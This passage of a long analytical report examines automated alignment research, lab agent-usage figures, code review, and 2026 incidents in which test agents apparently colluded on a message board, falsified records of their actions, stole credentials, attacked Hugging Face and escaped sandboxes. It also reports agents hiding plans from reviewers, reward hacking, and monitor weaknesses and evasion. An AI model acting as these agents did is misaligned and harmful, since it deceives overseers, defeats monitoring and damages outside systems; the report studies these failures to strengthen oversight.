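where p is the share of recent methods in each family. Equal use of all eight gives 3 bits, and using only one gives 0. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits. That is about what a team would have if 92% of its methods belonged to one family and 8% to another.

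The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The August agents used a newer model, began with a shared survey of the literature and worked on problems for which good published methods already existed. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and an extra suggestion adds little in that situation. In April, the standard methods did badly, so having the agents try different approaches may have been more valuable. The April study also compared only one team of each kind, and when Chen and colleagues repeated some of their runs, the results varied more than the differences they were trying to measure.

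Chen and colleagues note that the August study also did not test whether human ideas help at all, since every agent had read papers by human researchers. When they removed the literature survey from a run without internet access, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop is at least a hint that the agents still depend on earlier human work.

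People's more important contribution was choosing the measures. When a team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection using one benchmark instead of three, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on another and −11.9% on the third, where it made the model worse. The researchers then gave three teams one jailbreak benchmark each. All three improved on their own benchmark, with almost no average change on the ones they had not seen. The agents needed someone to choose a varied set of tests and decide which side effects were unacceptable, though they did not need an expert to suggest a method.

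### The 39 flagged methods

After each August run, another monitor searched the full record of every attempt for cheating, including the agent's written reasoning. The records were too long to read at once, so the monitor divided them into sections, rated each section for suspicion from 1 to 5, and kept the highest rating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reread the suspicious records in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those methods.

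In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

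Resubmitting a model is a minor offence that a simple rule could prevent. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer are more worrying, although they make up only 0.5% of the methods, because an agent that hides its actions from the reviewer defeats the purpose of review. The agent and the reviewer were copies of the same model.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. If the monitor caught half, the true rate was nearly 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions when it misbehaves. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more determined to score well could select only its best runs or tamper with the scoring.

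Cheating can be hard to find even when agents don't hide it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses the April weak-to-strong problem as one of 13 tasks in a benchmark that tests how well monitors detect reward hacking by agents running GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The median length of its 169 records is more than a million characters, and a typical record contains 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The benchmark does not repeat the comparison between agents and people.

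### Claude Sonnet 5 and the early Opus model

Most of the August experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones, but a lab would eventually want an existing model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 help align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment-related training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

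Sonnet 5 could create training data but not propose new training methods. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent test. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect features of the audit. The released model's training also had to address many problems that the audit does not cover, such as political bias.

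The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger system. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could change the model's behaviour again.

Anthropic describes the dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would use about 36 million, many of which presumably serve other purposes. Chen and colleagues make a smaller claim in the paper, comparing the 2,400 examples with about 300,000 preference pairs for one open model and 1.4 million for another. They caution that the finding does not apply to alignment overall.

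### A narrower title

Chen, Wen and Kirchner first titled the August study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures". In the first version, they wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead. They also wrote there that the methods "largely" preserve general capabilities, a qualifier the first version sometimes omitted.

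The revised wording fits the evidence better. People chose the benchmarks, language models graded some of the answers, and instruction-following fell every time. The new title also makes clear that the agents worked on faults researchers had already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say an agent has nothing to improve against when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and they propose training models to predict such faults before they appear.

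Some press coverage overstates the papers' results. Clubic reports the April result as Claude solving an open safety problem with a 97% success rate, compared with 23% for people. The 97% comes from a PGR of 0.97, which means the student recovered nearly all of the difference between two levels of accuracy, on one dataset with one pair of small models.

Clubic also quotes researchers who doubt that AI can do original research alone, though they were not responding to Anthropic's study. In a study that judged only two agent-written papers, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University found that agents gave up promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that both people and agents could miss systematic errors in such work.

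## What the labs' own records show

OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how their own researchers use agents, and more followed that autumn. Unlike the experiments, these figures cover ordinary work across a whole research organisation, but AI models did much of the grading.

### Agent time at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The total includes both agents that people start directly and subagents that other agents start. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

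Kahn reported the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the total counts every hour an agent works, including hours spent on a mistaken idea, and it counts each agent's hours separately when several work on the same problem.

OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher was by then running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Calendar days include weekends, so this number is not directly comparable with the mid-August figure of 3.1 per human workday. If people work five days in seven, it equals about 8 agent-workdays per human workday (5.7 × 7 / 5), about 2.6 times the mid-August figure.

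### The daily bill

OpenAI values this work at the API prices an outside customer would pay. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An eight-hour day of human time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. The September row below is calculated from the growth rates in OpenAI's November update.

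| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Compared with $1,200 | 90th percentile, per day | Compared with $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | 0.5 times | over $7,000 | 5.8 times |
| September | about $1,500 | 1.2 times | about $11,200 | 9.3 times |
| October | $2,400 | 2 times | $23,000 | 19 times |

At these prices, a typical researcher's agents cost twice as much as the researcher by October. OpenAI itself pays less if its API prices are above the cost of running the models. Customers' payments also help cover the cost of training, which OpenAI has to pay whether or not its own researchers use the models. If running a model costs a third of the API price, the October median would be $800 a day, less than the cost of the researcher. The true share could be quite different, and this estimate excludes the opportunity cost of using the processors.

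The August figures do give a rough minimum for the price of an hour of agent time. A tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths used at least $600, so the average was at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

Dividing the spending by 24.8 hours gives $38 an hour, if the spending and the running time cover the same people. The same calculation gives at least $51 for October. The AAR studies reported $22 and $4 an hour. OpenAI's agents may use more expensive models or process more text per hour, but either way the $4 figure is not a reliable estimate of what everyday research costs.

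OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a researcher's time is worth $1,200 a day, 40% of headcount is worth $480 per researcher per day, a fifth of the October median bill. The headcount would match the bill only if a researcher's time were worth $750 an hour. That is possible at a company with OpenAI's revenue per employee, but the question was hypothetical and the staff who answered it don't pay for the agents.

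### Tasks that agents finish alone

To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks researchers had given them, and grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. In September the company reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

The November update gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. They also varied greatly with the kind of work:

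| Task | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

The second and fourth rows come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), by the Russian site iXBT. The 29% is discouraging for safety research, which needs many new tests and test environments. Agents presumably completed some of the remaining 75% of tasks in the last row after a person stepped in, though *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts the whole 75% as failures.

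An agent that usually fails can still save people time. Suppose someone reviews every attempt and does the task personally when the agent has failed. Delegating then saves human time as long as

review time < success rate × time the task takes a person

For a six-hour task, the limit on review time was 47 minutes in March and 2.1 hours in October. Few code changes need two hours of review, so on these figures, trying an agent first is now worthwhile for most six-hour tasks. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.

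The improvement may not come entirely from better models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, and success rates would rise if people learned what agents are bad at and stopped giving them those tasks. The September analysis also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. That is sensible when measuring coding, but in alignment research the tasks with uncertain outcomes are often the ones that most need a good judge.

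High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share understates its importance, since a one-page plan can direct a week of coding, so it helps to know who had the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers did the same for GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are the researchers' own recollections and may overstate the human contribution.

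### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of research work on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main levels:

- **AL0:** AI plays no part.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
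- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involvement.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of all the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks. It drew these from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of AI contribution.

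Using Claude for both jobs makes correlated errors more likely. If Claude tends to overstate what an agent did without help, the judge may well accept the overstatement. A panel of staff could check for this by rating a random sample of the categories, although staff who work with Claude all day have their own biases.

A sharp line between levels can also exaggerate change. If engineers used to approve each step of a task and now approve only the result, every such task moves from AL3 to AL4 at once, even if Claude improved gradually. The sample also comes from written records, which cover an agent's work at length but may omit a decision that two researchers make over lunch, so the index could miss some of the most human parts of the work.

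Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. At this scale, the price of agent time does matter to a lab. Running that many agents all year would cost about $1.1 billion at $4 an hour. At OpenAI's minimum of $38 an hour, it would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spends on computing.

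People could not review all the results either. Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that each agent produced one result every two hours and a person needed an hour to check it. The agents would produce 2.52 million results a week, and Anthropic would need 63,000 people to each spend 40 hours a week reviewing them.

### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic has also studied how its staff spend their time with agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' total working hours passed people's in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees.

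Those agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, but the waiting limits how much time faster agents would save. If the agents did their part instantly, a session would still take 80% as long, whereas if people always answered at once, it would take 20% as long. Many people are presumably directing another agent, or asleep, while the first one waits.

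The share of sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some of this is time that staff previously spent directing junior colleagues, so not all of it is extra. But a company that counts only the hours its agents save will overestimate the gain.

### Code review when output doubles

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can question or approve before it enters the main code. This review is one of the few kinds of human oversight that leave a good record, and the best long-term data on it come from outside the AI labs.

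He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed trends that affected everybody by using developers who never adopted it as a comparison group. For example, if an adopter's output rose by 50% while the others' rose by 10%, the researchers would attribute a 36% increase to AI (1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 1.36).

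Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising as the developer gained experience. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company got close to its target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, the company had in effect moved much of its oversight from people to AI. Automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

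The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes. This is good evidence for automated review of ordinary software, because a serious fall in quality should have raised those figures. But if the share stays constant, twice as many changes means about twice as many reversals. The reversal rate also misses faults that nobody noticed. Customers will quickly report a broken login page, but a badly chosen control in a safety experiment may never cause a visible failure.

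Open-source AI projects are closer to research. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably explain it.

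The review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", a group of contributors associated with heavy use of agents. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, at about 50%, before any of the pull requests showed signs of AI.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and 61% have no recorded review. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so some of the 61% did get human attention.

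Careful review seems to take longer for AI code than for human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. If a team doubled its output and AI wrote all of it, reviewers would face about 2.2 times as many rounds (2 × 1.118), a workload that makes approving without comment understandable.

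Human attention doesn't always go where the risk is highest, either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than changes from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work made without AI. Low-risk changes might explain some of this, but to use its reviewers' time well, a lab should probably assign reviews by risk instead of leaving people to choose.

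### Whether the research itself goes faster

More agent hours and more code matter little unless they speed up research. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025. Researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects.

Progress in the models is a better measure of output. iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that the field has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small compared with an 11-fold rise in agent time between May and October, but the comparison isn't fair yet because research from October will mostly appear in later models.

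Anthropic gave METR, an outside organization, access to internal data and staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

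METR's estimate is much lower than some employees' impressions. In informal Slack polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may be exaggerating, but both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would go

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2 times as fast

METR's figure may itself be too high because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify and because the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow.

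Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety, but the redactions mean that even an independent review depends on what the company agrees to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls the available evidence almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

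### How much of it is safety research

Very little of this data separates safety research from other research, but Anthropic's figures on computing power do. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Large training runs may explain the difference, since they use an enormous amount of computing power and mostly serve capabilities.

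Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. That is fair, and the 6% figure does not measure safety's share of the company's effort. The figure also comes from a single week, which could have been unusual.

OpenAI measured people's time instead. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New hires and transfers from other teams both contributed, and growth sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was putting more people on safety while agents took on more of its research. It may have needed them to supervise the agents or deal with the consequences of the attack, or it may have given safety a higher priority.

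These numbers don't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, a question Chan and colleagues raised in March. OpenAI could help answer it by publishing its agents' success rates for each research area, as it already does for each type of task. If agents succeed without human help half as often in alignment as in pretraining, the same number of agents will help alignment much less.

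## Monitoring, incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit known flaws in software, and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the program that would score them.

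*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

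Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July.

### A record too long to read

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were several million tokens long.

The record included about 63,000 messages, not counting files. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need 525 hours to read them, or 13 working weeks. The transcripts are far longer. If they averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

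1,500,000 / 250 = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours per transcript

1,300 transcripts × 100 hours = 130,000 hours

That is 65 years of full-time work, which would cost $19.5 million at $150 an hour. This work would cover one week of one evaluation, whereas Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at any one time on a single internal platform.

The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is 2% of the estimated cost of human reading, but about 19 times what the investigators' own time would have cost at $150 an hour and eight hours a day. A fuller investigation would need much more human time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks it could take weeks or months to trace misbehaviour back to its causes in training and judge the developer's remedies.

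### What people and AI reviewers contributed

The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large nested teams. They sorted the messages into categories, looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to read. For example, they searched every transcript for signs that an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, and found clear evidence in 96, or about 7%. Nobody could have done that search by hand in six days. The search missed at least one case, the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

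People chose the questions, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and checked whether the record was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how it had built the set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. An AI given only the first 285 transcripts would have missed most of the agents involved, however carefully it analysed them.

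The AI reviewers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Together they wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They tried to check the AI's work, but the passages were hard to understand without a lot of context, so they often had to trust it.

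The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second AI reviewer, which made the account less accurate. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

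GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, powering about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company might have been a more independent reviewer, but OpenAI would have had to show confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### AI monitors at work

Before July, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs. None of these monitors ran on the evaluations behind the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

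OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

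Monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the inference it covers. If an hour of agent time costs $38, the minimum estimated earlier from OpenAI's spending, monitoring it costs about $7.60. The same money buys three minutes of an expert's time, far too little to follow an hour of agent work. AI is therefore the only affordable way to routinely monitor everything agents do.

OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate alongside that cost, and the human workload depends heavily on it. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a day, ten sessions contain serious misbehaviour, and the monitors catch nine of the ten:

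| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time at 30 minutes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% | 5 hours |

At a rate of 1%, more than 60 people would do nothing but clear false alarms, and they might well start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic uses AI to flag faulty training environments, the tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer.

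Speed is another reason to rely less on people. On 11 July, the agents had Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its systems. A system that takes up to 30 minutes to alert someone, then allows 30 more for a decision, could be too slow to prevent that. Anthropic's new monitor for risky evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI also wants to shut down severe cases automatically.

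OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But while investigating the incident, the company improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, so the incident is a poor test of how well the monitors would catch new kinds.

### Astra's reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers, but that researchers worry this advantage may not last. In a later study, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told it was being monitored. Larger models had more control, though OpenAI did not consider this a major risk at the time.

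The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report released with the model, concludes that Astra-class models "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions". OpenAI adds that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

A model that can hide its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. But if monitoring works only when a model is not trying to evade it, a clean record is weak evidence about a model that might be trying. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The detectors that inspect internal activity are one possibility, but the company gave no accuracy figures when it announced them.

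The agents in July were relatively easy to investigate. They wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it, even while some falsified records of their actions. Investigators could therefore compare what an agent said it was doing with what the record showed. If the agents had also disguised their reasoning, investigators would have had much less evidence. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

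### What the pauses cost

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed the work to resume one workload at a time. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

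The August restrictions on Astra, as noted earlier, cut Astra-class models' processors by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, while a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the fall. These figures also show how much computing went to each group before the change:

other models / Astra-class = (0.85 × 0.592) / 0.172 ≈ 2.9

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the processors. The restriction delayed work on one model, but total processor use fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the data also show what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The slowdowns Pachocki calls for would need limits on a lab's total training, because limiting a single model mostly moves the work elsewhere.

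OpenAI paused again in September, after another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it used teams of AI agents to test its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it now bars internet access while training its most advanced models. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

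After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems. At the end of August, some environments still needed human review.

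Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in early April. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers worked on this for 13 weeks, their time cost

150 people × 13 weeks × 40 hours × $150 = $11.7 million

Product teams paused most new features, so the larger loss may have been the new products they did not build. Axios mentions the transfers together with the summer's pauses, but the transfers started three months before the July incidents, so they were not a result of those incidents.

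The other large interruption that spring came directly from weak oversight. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one the AI flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat.

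Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to see how much harm such faults could do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test system and attacked other computers. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment concentrated the faults far more than normal training would, but it suggests that a missed fault can later cause much worse problems than a single bad result, so a month spent checking environments may be worthwhile.

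### More monitoring or slower scaling

One interpretation of these events is that labs need more AI monitoring. People could not have read the record, monitors were missing where the attack happened, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes overruled correct AI warnings. Another is that the labs put too many capable agents to work before they could oversee them. The warnings at OpenAI before the attack support this second view:

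| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |

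The June alert worked, and people found the message board behind it. More monitors would not have helped unless someone had understood the danger and stopped the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's new rule addresses this failure by requiring staff to pause the work if they are still unsure after 30 minutes.

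Cost does not explain the missing monitors well either. OpenAI already used AI to monitor other agents, and chose to focus that monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Anthropic says its own monitoring had a similar gap, because it usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It also acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the July incidents, so more audits of the same kind might have missed it too.

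On this evidence, the labs scaled up before their oversight was ready, and they now need more AI monitoring to supervise the agents they already run. If they add more agents along with the monitors, the gap in oversight could stay just as wide. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the August pause because she thinks labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees they will.

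The monitors also need checking. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, Fortune had reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not made this public.

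## Research without a clear score

A monitor can catch an agent stealing credentials, but a lab also needs to know whether the agent's research is good. In Anthropic's two studies, agents beat people on problems with an automatic score. The case for cheap AI labour is weakest where no score exists, because somebody has to read the research and judge it.

### Two papers and their reviewers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the findings. The paper's authors, who know the question extremely well, then grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

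The team used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a model's persona may affect how likely it is to cheat during training. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed.

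Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for processors, and web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The persona agent studied five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, without a principled reason for choosing them. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. It had also trained the model on text typical of that trait, so the count could rise without any deeper change in the persona. Its results suggested that changing the model's weights worked no better than an existing method in a fair comparison.

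The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent instead recommended a detector that Nguyen thought largely copied earlier methods. That detector's score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in data to 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

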